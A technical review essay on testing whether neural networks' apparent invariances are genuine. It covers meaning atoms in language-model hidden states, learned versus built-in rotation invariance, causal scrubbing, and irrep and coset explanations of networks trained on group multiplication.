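A subspace has no preferred axes. The directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ span the plane, but so do any other two at right angles, so we can't assign a meaning to a single direction without a reason to choose it. *Invariant Atoms* (Ahtesham and Zhong, 2026) addresses this by requiring each change of meaning to use only a few directions. Suppose negating a sentence moves its hidden state by $(1, 0)$ and changing its tense moves it by $(0, 1)$. One number describes each change if these two directions are the axes, but each change needs two numbers if the axes are turned by 45 degrees, and keeping only one of them would leave an error of 0.71.

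Their method learns 256 directions, called atoms, that all the anchors share. Let the columns of $A$ be the atoms, and let $\alpha$ be a list of 256 coefficients of which at most 32 are not zero. Apart from constant factors, training minimises the average of

$$\|\Delta z^{\text{m}} - A\alpha\|^2 + c_1\,\|A^\top \Delta z^{\text{w}}\|^2 + c_2\,\|A^\top A - I\|^2.$$

The first term rewards atoms that reconstruct changes of meaning, the second penalises atoms that respond to rewording, and the third keeps the atoms nearly at right angles to one another. Rotating the atoms within their subspace leaves the second and third terms unchanged, so only the limit of 32 coefficients in the first term determines the choice of axes.

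Ahtesham and Zhong ran the training five times for each of seven models to see whether it finds the same atoms each time. They matched the atoms of different runs as closely as possible, and the average cosine similarity between matched atoms was 0.66 to 0.77. Between 24% and 47% of atoms had a match with a similarity above 0.9. All five runs started from the same principal components. The trained atoms ended up far from those components, with a similarity of about 0.3, but runs from different starting points might still find other atoms, so Ahtesham and Zhong don't claim that the atoms are unique.

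The measure of success is the atoms' squared response to a change of meaning, divided by their average squared response to rewordings of the same anchor. A ratio above 1 means that meaning has the larger effect. The average ratio ranged from 1.05 to 2.05 across the seven models, compared with 0.57 to 0.86 for random directions. The ratios below 1 for random directions show that a rewording in these data usually moves the hidden state further than a change of meaning does, perhaps because many of the meaning changes replace only a word or two. Training without the penalty on rewording gave ratios of 0.58 to 1.02, so the penalty produces most of the selectivity.

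The average combines scores that differ widely between kinds of meaning. In the six models the paper breaks down in full, negation scored between 1.7 and 4.8, but replacing one entity with another, such as dolphins with whales, scored only 0.49 to 0.68. So for entities, the atoms respond more to how a sentence is worded than to what it is about.

### Tests on new wording and new topics

The rewordings come in eight styles, including formal, casual, verbose and passive. Ahtesham and Zhong left two styles out of training at a time and then tested the atoms on them. The ratio stayed above 1 in every model. It rose for questions and passives but fell to between 60% and 68% of its training value for simplified and verbose sentences. They also withheld 284 of the 1,400 groups completely. The ratio on these groups ranged from 0.96 to 1.76 and was below 1 only in DeepSeek-MoE.

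The language model Mistral-7B had written the variants, so the atoms might have learned patterns specific to its writing. When Ahtesham and Zhong tested the atoms on variants written by Qwen2.5-7B, the ratio rose by 11–33%. Atoms trained on Qwen's variants and tested on Mistral's kept only 31–68% of their ratio, though it remained above 1. The size of the separation therefore depends heavily on who or what writes the variants.

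A ratio above 1 is evidence of selectivity only if random directions score lower on the same sentences. On 210 further pairs with very small edits, the shared atoms scored 1.61 for Qwen and 1.68 for Mistral. Random directions scored 1.32 and 1.54, so most of the apparent selectivity in this test came from the sentences.

The intervention in this paper has better controls than the swaps. Ahtesham and Zhong took 500 pairs of an anchor and a sentence with a changed meaning, approximated the difference between their hidden states with a combination of atoms, and subtracted that combination from the second sentence's state. Depending on the model, this removed a median of 7% to 29% of the divergence between the two sentences' next-token probabilities. Subtracting other atoms scaled to the same length, or the right atoms with shuffled coefficients, removed almost none of it, so the size of the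 subtracted vector alone can't explain the effect. But that vector approximates the actual difference, so any good approximation might work. Principal components reconstruct these differences almost as well as the atoms do, and Ahtesham and Zhong didn't try them in this experiment.

They also used the atoms to match a paraphrase to its anchor among all 1,400. This gave the right anchor in 29% to 46% of cases, well above the rate for the same number of principal components. The unprocessed hidden states did better than the atoms in five of the seven models, though they have the advantage of containing many more numbers. Even so, filtering out wording didn't generally make sentences easier to identify by meaning.

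### Deciding what counts as the same meaning

Xin Zhong is an author of both papers, and both use 1,400 groups of synthetic sentences built in much the same way, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

Acevedo, Laio and Baroni, who work elsewhere, define meaning by translation. In *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026), they averaged the hidden states of a sentence's translations into Arabic, Chinese, German, Italian, Spanish and Turkish. If $T$ is this average and $X$ is the hidden state of the English original, they removed the shared component by computing

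$$X - \frac{X \cdot T}{|T|^2}\,T.$$

In DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, removing this component from the activations for a sentence and its English paraphrase made those activations much less similar. The average included neither English sentence, so the translations and the paraphrase must share something in the model's activations that doesn't depend on particular English words.

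Acevedo and colleagues then built a second average from sentences with the same grammatical pattern but different meanings. Removing the meaning component hardly affected the similarity of sentences with the same grammar, but removing the grammar component had a stronger effect on the similarity of paraphrases, so meaning and grammar are only partly separate. Paraphrases were dissimilar in the early layers and most similar in the middle ones. Smaller models from two other families showed the same overall pattern. These measurements describe how the activations are arranged, but don't test whether the model uses the shared component to produce its output.

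*LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations* (2026) intervened on internal representations by moving them from one programming prompt to another. The transfer usually worked even when the two prompts described the task in different words, though less often than when the descriptions were identical. Averaging the representation over four phrasings appeared to reduce this gap. The paper concludes that the representation is "not perfectly invariant to wording".

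All of these results depend on someone's judgement of which sentences mean the same. One of Dasgupta and colleagues' anchors asks for the cognitive benefits of regular meditation. They labelled a request to explain its "mental effects" as a rewording, although effects can be harmful, and a request for its "psychological benefits" as a change of meaning. Many readers would label the two the other way round. The researchers also tested harder cases, such as "I saw the man with a telescope", which leaves open who had the telescope. But they scored the method by the share of the difference that fell in the nuisance part, and counted a low share as good even for harmless rewordings. If that share describes the rewordings themselves, a good separation should make it high.

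Turkish has one pronoun for "he" and "she", so a Turkish translation can lose a distinction that every English paraphrase would keep. Whether tone counts as part of meaning is also open. Both sets of synthetic data treat a casual version of a formal question as equivalent to it. A researcher who regards tone as part of the message would move the casual versions to the examples that differ in meaning, and the same calculation would then favour directions that respond to tone.

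## Testing whether an invariance is genuine

Two networks can classify rotated images about equally well even though only one of them processes every rotation in the same way. *On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying* (Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues, 2023) compares such a pair on handwritten digits turned by multiples of 90 degrees. The network with rotation invariance built in was 94.6% accurate, and the one that learned from rotated examples was 94.0% accurate. The researchers then computed saliency maps, which mark the pixels that matter most for an answer, and turned the maps back to a common orientation. The average similarity between the maps was 1.00 for the first network and 0.17 for the second.

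An invariance is genuine if the model's computation makes it hold over a stated range of inputs, beyond the examples used to find it. Otherwise it is an incidental regularity, which can come from limited data, a model that responds weakly to all input changes, or a search through many candidate invariances.

### Built-in and learned invariance

The networks were five-layer perceptrons with about 230,000 parameters, trained on 10,000 images. Moskalev and colleagues left out the digit 9, which looks like an upside-down 6. In the built-in design, the first layer applies the same weights in all four orientations and pools the results, so the output cannot depend on the input's orientation. The second network was an ordinary perceptron trained on randomly rotated digits. The third had the same design and training as the second, but was also penalized when rotating a digit changed its output. The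 researchers repeated the experiment with three sideways shifts instead of the four rotations.

They used three measures. Let $f(x)$ be the logits, the scores that the network converts into class probabilities $p(x)$. Let $m(x)$ be the saliency map, and let $g$ be a rotation. For each pair of $x$ and $gx$, the measures are

$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(gx)\big), \qquad \tfrac{1}{2}\|f(x) - f(gx)\|^2, \qquad \frac{m(x)\cdot g^{-1}m(gx)}{\|m(x)\|\,\|g^{-1}m(gx)\|}.$$

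The first is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities, the second is the change in the logits, and the third is the cosine similarity of the two saliency maps after applying $g^{-1}$ to the second map to undo the transformation.

| Transformation | Network | Accuracy | Probability error | Logit error | Saliency similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | Built-in | 94.6% | 0.0 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
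| Rotation | Augmented | 94.0% | 0.3 | 98.6 | 0.17 |
| Rotation | Augmented, with penalty | 87.9% | 0.0 | 0.02 | 0.95 |
| Shift | Built-in | 96.6% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.00 |
| Shift | Augmented | 96.2% | 0.1 | 50.8 | 0.57 |
| Shift | Augmented, with penalty | 93.1% | 0.0 | 0.01 | 0.95 |

The logit error can be large even when the model's prediction barely changes. If the logits for two classes move from (20, 0) to (10, 0), the logit error is 50, but the probability of the first class stays above 0.9999. Moskalev and colleagues adjusted the strength of the penalty until the saliency similarity reached at least 0.95, so the similarity of 0.95 in the penalised networks is not an independent finding.

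They conclude that the augmented network learned a separate set of features for each orientation. Two functions show how outputs can agree when the computations differ. Suppose the training points are (2, 0), (0, 2), (−2, 0) and (0, −2), so that a quarter turn maps each point to another. Both $x^2 + y^2$ and $x^2 + y^2 + 5x^2y$ equal 4 at all four points. The gradient of the first function is (4, 0) at (2, 0) and (0, 4) at (0, 2). Turning the gradient at (0, 2) back by a quarter turn gives the gradient at (2, 0), so their similarity is 1. The second function's gradients at these points are (4, 20) and (0, 4), and their similarity after the same turn is only 0.20. The functions' outputs also differ at new points. At (1, 1) and (−1, −1), the first function equals 2, while the second equals 7 and −3.

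### What happens when the inputs change

Moskalev and colleagues next tested the trained networks on inputs that drifted away from the training data. They blended each digit with an image from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing:

$$(1 - \beta)\times\text{digit} + \beta\times\text{clothing}.$$

As $\beta$ rises from 0 to 1, the digit fades into a shirt or a shoe. The augmented network's invariance deteriorated rapidly, even after a slight drift. The probability error stayed low for the penalised network and for the built-in one, whose design guarantees it. This test needs no correct labels, which helps because a blend of a 3 and a shirt has no obvious label. The built-in networks also performed better than the augmented ones under drift by the accuracy measure. The penalised network performed better than the augmented one for shifts but not for rotations.

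Several later studies tested learned symmetries in other models, with mixed results. None is a direct replication, because they used different data and measures.

Interatomic potentials predict the energy of a group of atoms and the forces on them. The true energy doesn't depend on which way the group faces. In *How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries*, Domina, Abbott and colleagues (2026) studied PET, a transformer without built-in rotation symmetry that learns from rotated structures. The median ratio of its equivariance error to its total prediction error was 10% for energy, 31% for forces and 26% for stress. In *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials*, Hänseroth and Dreßler (2026) instead compared the symmetry error of potentials with its exact value, zero. By this standard, a built-in symmetry fails only by rounding error,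 while a symmetry learned from rotated data leaves a measurable dependence on orientation. The learned symmetry is therefore approximate, but its error is often small compared with the model's other errors.

Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, report the clearest evidence that learned invariance can extend beyond its training range. They trained a small transformer to classify three-dimensional shapes made of points, using a limited range of rotations, shifts or changes of scale, and it remained approximately invariant to larger ones. One likely reason is that attention, the step in which a transformer compares points, can rely on inner products of their coordinates, which rotations don't change. The transformer had much more difficulty with transformations that don't preserve angles. This experiment changed the size of the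 transformation but kept the same kinds of shape, whereas Moskalev and colleagues kept the rotations and changed the images, so a network could pass either test and fail the other.

In *Measuring the Symmetry–Data Exchange Rate* (2026), networks trained on transformed copies often failed to reach a target that an equivariant network reached. Averaging the trained network's outputs over the whole orbit of each test input closed the gap, since such an average is exactly invariant for any network. *Data Augmentation and Regularization for Learning Group Equivariance* (2025) shows theoretically that augmentation can lead to an equivariant network if training also includes suitable regularisation. *Do we need equivariant models for molecule generation?* (2025) cites evidence on both sides, including one comparison in which equivariant networks had no advantage at classifying images. In another,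 on spherical images, augmented networks did not match equivariant ones even with more data and larger models.

### Becoming invariant by responding less

A network can also become invariant to rotation by responding less to every kind of change. Moskalev and colleagues give a short proof and an experiment to support this explanation for the penalised networks.

The proof concerns a linear network $h(x) = Wx$. Let $G$ be the matrix of the transformation, and let $\epsilon = x - Gx$ be the difference between an input and its transformed copy. The logit error is $\tfrac{1}{2}\|W\epsilon\|^2$, and its gradient with respect to $W$ is $W\epsilon\epsilon^\top$. If training reduces only this error, in very small steps, then

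$$\frac{dW}{dt} = -W\epsilon\epsilon^\top, \qquad W(t) = W(0)\,e^{-\epsilon\epsilon^\top t}.$$

The exponential shrinks the network's response along $\epsilon$ towards zero and leaves its response in every direction perpendicular to $\epsilon$ unchanged. So the largest singular value of $W$, the greatest factor by which the network can stretch a change in its input, cannot grow.

For example, suppose the transformation swaps two inputs and $x = (1, 0)$, so that $\epsilon = (1, -1)$. Weights that start at (3, 1) end at (2, 2). The response to the step (1, −1) falls from 2 to 0, but the response to (1, 1) stays at 4. The strongest response to any step of length 1 drops from 3.16 to 2.83.

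The proof shows only that the greatest sensitivity does not increase, not that the network loses sensitivity to every perturbation. The network loses sensitivity to more perturbations as the penalty covers more inputs and transformations, because each pairing of an input with a transformation adds another $\epsilon$. The digit images have 36 by 36 pixels, or 1,296 in total. A linear network whose output is unchanged by quarter turns of every such image must give equal weight to any four pixels that rotate into one another, so it can respond to only 324 independent directions, however it became invariant.

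For the nonlinear networks, the evidence is experimental. Moskalev and colleagues measured the largest singular value of the Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which the outputs respond to the inputs. They tried penalizing the change in the probabilities, in the logits, and in the logits relative to their size. All three penalties made the largest singular value considerably smaller than in networks trained with augmentation alone, and also reduced accuracy. The result for the relative penalty is especially informative because a network can't lower that penalty just by shrinking all its logits. However, the largest singular value measures only the response in a network's most sensitive direction, so the networks could have kept their sensitivity in other directions.

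A penalty that encourages symmetry doesn't always reduce accuracy. *Learning Inter-Atomic Potentials without Explicit Equivariance* (2025) describes a transformer trained to make its internal activations change predictably when a molecule rotates. Its average force error was 255 meV/Å, compared with 600 meV/Å for a version trained with augmentation alone. Its advantage in predicting energy largely disappeared with more training data. The kind of symmetry may explain why accuracy didn't fall, because an equivariant layer can still respond to rotation as long as it does so predictably.

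### Whether the saliency maps are at fault

A low saliency similarity could also come from the method used to produce the maps. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, tested explanation methods on networks whose invariance they knew exactly. In one example, a network gave exactly the same probability for a picture of a T-shirt and a shifted copy. A faithful saliency map should shift with the picture, but the map from Gradient SHAP changed in other ways.

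Crabbé and van der Schaar prove that common saliency methods respect a network's invariance if the transformation leaves the baseline unchanged and only rearranges the input features, as a quarter turn rearranges pixels. Gradient SHAP may not meet the first condition, because it compares an image with random baseline images, which may look different after a shift. Moskalev and colleagues use integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a baseline to the image. Its score of 1.00 on the network with built-in invariance indicates that it respects an exact invariance.

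A method that works for exact invariance may fail when the invariance is only approximate. Crabbé and van der Schaar trained a convolutional network on shifted images until its predictions were almost invariant, but its saliency maps still lost much of their symmetry. In other networks, the predictions stayed nearly invariant throughout training while the gradients lost their equivariance. A small, rapid oscillation in the function can cause this. For example, adding $0.01\sin(1000x)$ to $x^2 + y^2$ changes the function by at most 0.01 but its gradient by up to 10.

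Integrated gradients smooth out some of these ripples, but the 2023 study then makes the maps sensitive to small changes again. Before comparing the maps, Moskalev and colleagues discard every value below 90% of a map's maximum. Suppose two distant pixels have scores of 1.00 and 0.89. Only the first is kept. If a rotation reverses the two scores, only the other pixel is kept, and a similarity that was 0.99 before the cut falls to about zero. The figure of 0.17 therefore shows that the augmented network is not exactly invariant, but it does not reliably measure how differently the network processes the four orientations. The drift experiment is better evidence because it compares the network's outputs without using saliency maps.

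### New inputs, new transformations and new classes

Researchers should first test an invariance on inputs they didn't use to find it. If it holds for these inputs, they can rule out a coincidence of the original examples. They have to transform the new inputs themselves, because an ordinary test set shares the gaps in the training data. Lawrence and colleagues found a high degree of asymmetry in every benchmark dataset they measured.

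Tests also need transformations that were not used in training, such as 45-degree turns for a network trained on quarter turns. Passing at new angles still doesn't show that the network handles mirror images correctly. Many interatomic potentials have rotations built in but not reflections, so Hänseroth and Dreßler test reflections separately. They use a crystal in which only mirror symmetry forces one component of the stress to be zero, while symmetry under a half turn is enough to force two others to zero. If a potential gets only the first component wrong, the error comes from how it handles reflections.

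The next check is whether the invariance transfers to classes that the network has not seen transformed. If it does not, the network has learned a separate invariance for each class rather than a general rule. In *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?*, Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) studied a mild version of this problem with handwritten Japanese characters. They built 30 training sets for each of three transformations: rotating the character, changing the brightness of the background, and thickening or thinning the strokes. Class sizes in each set ranged from 4,828 examples down to five. For all three transformations, the networks were less invariant on smaller classes. Showing the small classes more often in training helped but left a clear gap. The trend also remained when every class had the same number of original characters and only the number of transformed copies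 differed, so its main cause was the variety of transformations in each class.

Even the smallest classes in that study contained a few transformed examples. In *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, Perin and Deny (2024) trained networks on digits in eight orientations but left out every upright image of one digit, such as 5. A perceptron, a convolutional network and a vision transformer all did much worse on the upright 5s than on ordinary test images, and training for more than 1,000 passes through the data didn't help.

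Accuracy on the missing pose improved when the rotations were closer together. Perin and Deny explain this with a theory of very wide networks, in which success depends on neighbouring poses looking similar and different digits looking distinct. On this account, the networks fill a gap using nearby poses of the same digit, without applying what they learned from other digits. Perin and Deny conclude that conventional networks have no mechanism for learning symmetries that aren't built into their design. Results from Santos-Escriche and colleagues suggest that this conclusion is too broad, at least for transformers that receive coordinates instead of pixels. Failing the transfer test also doesn't make an invariance incidental if it is claimed only for the classes where it holds.

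### Random changes, untrained networks and retraining

Comparing a transformation with random changes of equal size helps distinguish invariance to that transformation from general insensitivity, which is the main concern with penalised networks. For example, the function $0.001x$ appears invariant to rotation if the tolerance is 0.01. A quarter turn moves the point (1, 0) a distance of 1.41 and changes the function by only 0.001. But random moves of the same length also change it by at most 0.0014, so the function is insensitive to any move of this size, not just rotation. For $x^2 + y^2$, the quarter turn changes nothing, while random moves of that length raise the value by 2 on average.

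For images, the random changes should also be similar in kind to the transformation being tested. A rotation moves edges, whereas faint noise spread over all the pixels may have little effect on a network even when the total change in pixel values is the same. Random smooth distortions would be a fairer comparison for rotation.

Testing an untrained network of the same architecture shows how much of the invariance was present before training. Domina and colleagues found that PET's outputs were already mostly invariant when its weights were random. For the part of the stress that should not change under rotation, the symmetry error rose during training, because the first predictions were close to zero and therefore "trivially invariant". A low error in a trained network is not evidence that it learned the invariance if the untrained network has the same error. The invariance can still be genuine,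 since an invariance built into the architecture is also present before training. This check can rule out only the claim that training produced the invariance.

To test whether symmetry in the training data caused the invariance, researchers can break that symmetry in the data and retrain the same architecture. If the invariance persists, something else caused it, such as the architecture. Lin and colleagues made a similar comparison in an encoder-decoder network. At the bottleneck between the encoder and decoder, their invariance score was about 0.18 after training with augmentation and 0.09 without it, so augmentation didn't account for all of the score. Each retrained network starts from different random weights, so a fair comparison needs several runs of each kind.

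### Searching many candidates

Suppose a false invariance has a 1% chance of passing a test. If 1,000 false candidates are tested, about ten should pass. So if a search through 1,000 candidates returns 15 invariances, most of them may be false.

The simplest correction divides the error rate by the number of candidates. Here, each false candidate could then pass with a probability of only 0.00001, which keeps the chance of even one false find below 1%. A test this strict can reject real invariances. Researchers can instead retest the candidates that pass on new data. If ten false candidates pass the first test, on average only 0.1 will pass an independent second test with the same error rate.

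The count has to cover everything the researchers tried, including different layers, tolerances and subsets of the data. Methods that solve for a generator search infinitely many matrices at once, so there is no list of candidates to count, and LieGG can return false generators when data are missing. For these methods, testing the result on new data is a better safeguard than counting.

### Swapping activations within an equivalence class

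The checks so far compare a network's responses to different inputs. Resampling tests a claim about the inside of the network by replacing activations with others that should be equivalent if the claim is true. *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, turns this into a general procedure.

In the main example of causal scrubbing, a network receives three numbers and must determine whether either of the first two is greater than 3. The hypothesis is that component A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, component B does the same for the second, and the third number is irrelevant. The inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) both start with a number greater than 3, so they belong to the same equivalence class for A. If the hypothesis is right, A's activation on the second input can replace its activation on the first without affecting the answer. Causal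 scrubbing works backwards from the output and makes as many of these replacements as the hypothesis allows, choosing the donor inputs at random. Components that are irrelevant under the hypothesis can receive activations from any input. The procedure then measures how well the altered network performs.

Redwood Research tried it on a small transformer that checks whether brackets are balanced. On a scale where 100% is the original network's performance and 0% is its performance with shuffled labels, their full explanation recovered 72%. They also tested two explanations of how a two-layer language model continues a repeated sequence. The simple one recovered 35% of the performance, and the more detailed one 86%.

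The result of such a test depends on which components one replaces. Suppose a network computes $x^2 + y^2$ from two components, $x^2$ and $y^2$. For the input (3, 4), the components are 9 and 16. Replacing both with those of (5, 0), which are 25 and 0, leaves the output at 25, but this only evaluates the function at (5, 0), as an ordinary test of the output would. Replacing only the first gives 25 + 16 = 41, because both components change as the input moves around the circle, and their changes cancel only in the sum. Partial replacements, like the swaps of hidden-state parts in language models, can therefore show where a network discards information.

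Passing the test doesn't prove a hypothesis, for several reasons:

- A hypothesis can be too cautious. If it treats no two inputs as equivalent, it allows no replacements and passes perfectly.
- Two properties can be indistinguishable in the data. If every input lies on the $x$-axis, points at the same distance from the origin also have the same $|x|$, so the test can't tell which of the two the network uses.
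- The data may contain no suitable donor. If only one input has a certain property, the procedure cannot test the claim that all such inputs are equivalent.
- Errors can cancel. Redwood Research note that random replacements sometimes remove harmful variation and so make an incomplete explanation look better than it is. The average performance can also stay the same while individual answers change, so a test of invariance should compare each output with the original one.

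An imperfect score is also hard to interpret. One of the method's creators later wrote of such percentages, "I don't really know what those numbers mean." The essay *interpretability science* argues that a single percentage needs a reference distribution. A score of 72% would be easier to interpret if researchers knew how random hypotheses with equally many replacements usually score. The original procedure also accepts only donors that match exactly, so it must be modified to test a claim that allows a tolerance.

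### One result taken through the checks

In an invented example, a network identifies twelve species of tree from photographs of their leaves. A researcher tries 300 alterations on 200 photographs and finds one that seems to make no difference. Shifting the hue by up to 40 degrees changes the probability of the predicted species by less than 0.02 in at least 95% of cases.

| Check | Result | Consequence |
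|---|---|---|
| New photographs and new hue shifts | The change stays below 0.02 for 1,950 of 2,000 new photographs at shifts of up to 30 degrees, but for only 1,200 at 40 degrees | The claim shrinks to 30 degrees |
| A species never seen in other colours | The training photographs show ginkgo only in summer. All 40 ginkgo photographs in the new set exceed the limit | The claim excludes ginkgo |
| Random changes of equal size | Random colour changes alter the probability by 0.20 on average, and hue shifts by 0.01 | The network is not insensitive to colour changes in general |
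| Untrained network | Hue shifts alter the probability by 0.0009, and random colour changes by 0.0010 | The low absolute change is uninformative, but the ratio of the two effects fell from 0.9 to 0.05 in training |
| Retraining on summer photographs only | The ratio is about 0.7 in each of five runs | Seasonal colours in the training data are the likely cause |
| Correction for 300 candidates | If the true share were only 95%, a result as good as 1,950 in 2,000 would occur less than once in a million tests. The correction requires once in 30,000 | The search is unlikely to have produced the result by chance |

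The researcher now suspects that the network discards colour halfway through. She identifies 40 channels in a middle layer that respond to hue and predicts that later layers ignore them. She replaces the values of those channels with their values from a hue-shifted copy of the same photograph and leaves the rest of the layer unchanged. The probability changes by 0.12, although shifting the hue of the whole photograph changes it by only 0.01. Either later layers use these channels and changes elsewhere in the layer normally compensate for them, or the replacement has created a combination of activations that never occurs in practice. The output is still invariant for eleven species and hue shifts of up to 30 degrees, but her explanation of how the network achieves this has failed the test.

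## What an invariance leaves open about the mechanism

Even an exact and genuine invariance doesn't determine how a model computes its answer. In addition modulo 12, the arithmetic of a clock face, the pairs (3, 4) and (5, 2) both give 7. The answer never changes when one number rises by some amount and the other falls by the same amount. At least three programs have this invariance:

- A table lists the answer to each of the 144 pairs.
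- A dial turns by 30 degrees for every unit of the first number and then for every unit of the second, and the program reads off where it stops.
- The program adds the numbers in the ordinary way and subtracts 12 if the total is 12 or more. Feucht and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B does something similar with months.

The three programs give the same output for every input, so comparing inputs with outputs cannot tell them apart. The invariance requires the answer to have the form $F(x + y)$, but it does not determine how the program computes that answer. The programs differ only in their internal workings. For example, corrupting one entry of the table makes one answer wrong, whereas a dial that slips by 30 degrees makes every answer wrong.

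### Irreps of a cyclic group

Small networks that learn to multiply the elements of a finite group became a test case for this problem. The network receives two elements, $x$ and $y$, and has to predict their product. In addition modulo 12, for example, the elements are the numbers 0 to 11, which form a cyclic group. The mathematics of the task is fully known, and researchers can run the network on every possible input.

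The dial in the second program is an irrep of this group. It replaces each number by a rotation matrix:

$$\rho_k(x) = \begin{pmatrix} \cos\theta & -\sin\theta \\ \sin\theta & \cos\theta \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \theta = 30^\circ \times kx.$$

Multiplying two of these matrices adds their angles, so $\rho_k(x)\rho_k(y) = \rho_k(x + y)$. The whole number $k$ selects the irrep. With $k = 1$, each unit of $x$ turns the dial by 30 degrees, and with $k = 5$, by 150 degrees.

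To get an answer from the matrices, we can score each candidate $z$ by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of $\rho_k(x)\rho_k(y)\rho_k(z)^{-1}$, which is

$$2\cos\big(30^\circ \times k(x + y - z)\big).$$

The score is 2 when $z$ is correct, but with $k = 1$ the best wrong answers still score 1.73. Adding the scores for $k = 1$ and $k = 5$ gives 4 for the correct answer and at most 2 for any other. Using several irreps at once can therefore help a network separate the correct answer from the rest.

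*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposed that networks use this method for every finite group. Earlier work had found the sines and cosines of such rotations in networks trained on addition modulo 113.

### The permutations of five objects

Their main example was $S_5$, the group of the 120 permutations of five objects. The product $xy$ means applying $y$, then $x$, and the order usually matters. The group has seven irreps. The trivial irrep sends every permutation to 1. The sign irrep sends a permutation to 1 if it is made of an even number of swaps and to −1 if odd. The standard irrep consists of 4-by-4 matrices. It comes from the 5-by-5 matrices that rearrange five coordinates, after removing the direction in which all five coordinates are equal, which no rearrangement changes.

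Chughtai and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons. The neurons use the ReLU function, which keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero. The network first memorised its training pairs and only much later generalised to the rest, a pattern called grokking. They then looked for the irreps in the trained network:

- The network's output scores correlated at 0.77 with the traces from the standard irrep, at 0.51 with those from the sign irrep, and not at all with the others. Together the two explained 84.8% of the variation in the scores.
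- The weights that read the two inputs could have used 120 independent directions. They used 17, which are the 16 matrix entries of the standard irrep and the single entry of the sign irrep.
- Removing the part of the hidden activations that corresponds to the standard matrix of $xy$ raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, worse than the 4.79 of random guessing. Removing the parts that depend on $x$ alone or $y$ alone made no difference.

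They inferred that the network looks up the matrices $\rho(x)$ and $\rho(y)$, multiplies them in its hidden layer, and compares the product with each candidate. They could recover the matrix $\rho(xy)$ almost perfectly from the hidden activations.

This recovery shows that the hidden layer contains the information in the matrix $\rho(xy)$, but the network could have obtained that information without multiplying matrices. Any function of $xy$ that lies within the standard irrep is a weighted sum of the entries of $\rho(xy)$. If enough neurons contain different sums of this kind, we can solve for the entries, however the network computed the sums.

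### Counting shared cosets

*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2024) repeats the experiment with 128 networks trained on $S_5$ and 100 trained on $S_6$. It reports the same concentration on irreps but explains it differently.

Their explanation uses cosets. A subgroup is part of a group that is itself a group, such as the 24 permutations in $S_5$ that leave object 1 in place. Multiplying every member of a subgroup by one fixed element of the group gives a coset. For example, the 24 permutations that send object 1 to place 5 form a coset. Each subgroup divides the whole group into cosets of equal size.

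Suppose a neuron has to detect whether $xy$ sends object 1 to place 5. The permutation $y$ sends 1 to some place $q$, and $x$ sends some place $p$ to 5. The product sends 1 to 5 exactly when $p = q$. So the neuron can assign the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 to the five places and compute

$$\text{ReLU}(v_p - v_q).$$

If $p = q$, the difference is zero and the neuron does not fire. If $p = 2$ and $q = 3$, the difference is 2 and the neuron fires, which rules out every permutation that sends 1 to 5. If $p = 4$ and $q = 3$, the difference is −2 and the neuron does not fire, even though the places don't match. A second neuron with the signs reversed fires in this case. With such neurons for all 25 combinations of object and place, the network can identify any permutation.

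Several findings by Stander and colleagues support this account. For each neuron, they searched all 156 subgroups of $S_5$ for the one whose cosets best matched the neuron's input values. In most neurons, the remaining variation within cosets was less than a millionth of the total, far too little to have arisen by chance from the search. The output effects of neurons for the same coset had an average correlation of 0.81, while those of neurons for different but related subgroups had a correlation of about zero, even though these neurons often shared an irrep. When they replaced ReLU with the absolute value, which is nonzero for any mismatch, the loss fell. They found no evidence of matrix tables or matrix products, except for the sign irrep, where the matrices are single numbers.

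### Why the irreps appear either way

The two accounts predict the same pattern because, for the standard irrep, the trace and the number of shared cosets differ only by a constant. The trace of a permutation's standard matrix is the number of objects it leaves in place, minus 1. For the comparison of $xy$ with a candidate $z$, this gives

$$\text{tr}\,\rho(xyz^{-1}) = \big(\text{number of objects that } xy \text{ and } z \text{ send to the same place}\big) - 1.$$

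Two permutations share one coset for each object they send to the same place. If they agree on three objects, they share three of the 25 cosets and the trace is 2, one less than the number of shared cosets. Subtracting 1 from every candidate's score changes neither the ranking nor the predicted probabilities. A network that counts shared cosets and one that multiplies matrices could therefore have identical outputs on all 14,400 pairs of permutations.

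The weights look alike too. A neuron that assigns one value to each place where $y$ can send object 1 computes a weighted sum of entries in $y$'s 5-by-5 permutation matrix. If the five values add up to zero, as 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 do, this weighted sum lies entirely within the standard irrep. Such a neuron therefore passes every test for concentration on that irrep, even though it is a pure coset neuron.

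The matrix account gives no reason to expect neurons that are constant on cosets. The trace lies within the standard irrep, but it equals 4 only for the identity permutation, so it can't be constant on the cosets of any subgroup with more than one element. The presence of such neurons therefore favours the coset account. However, Stander and colleagues couldn't explain why a coset neuron nearly always concentrates on one irrep, even though the cosets of most subgroups involve several.

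### A circuit with both patterns

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found a structure that contains both patterns. In the standard irrep, there are five evenly spaced vectors in four-dimensional space that every permutation merely shuffles. Other irreps have larger sets of this kind. If $B$ is such a set and $v$ is a fixed vector, the score of a candidate $z$ is

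$$S(z) = -\sum_{b,\,b' \in B} b^\top \rho(z)\,b'\;\text{ReLU}\big(b^\top\rho(x)\,v - v^\top\rho(y)\,b'\big).$$

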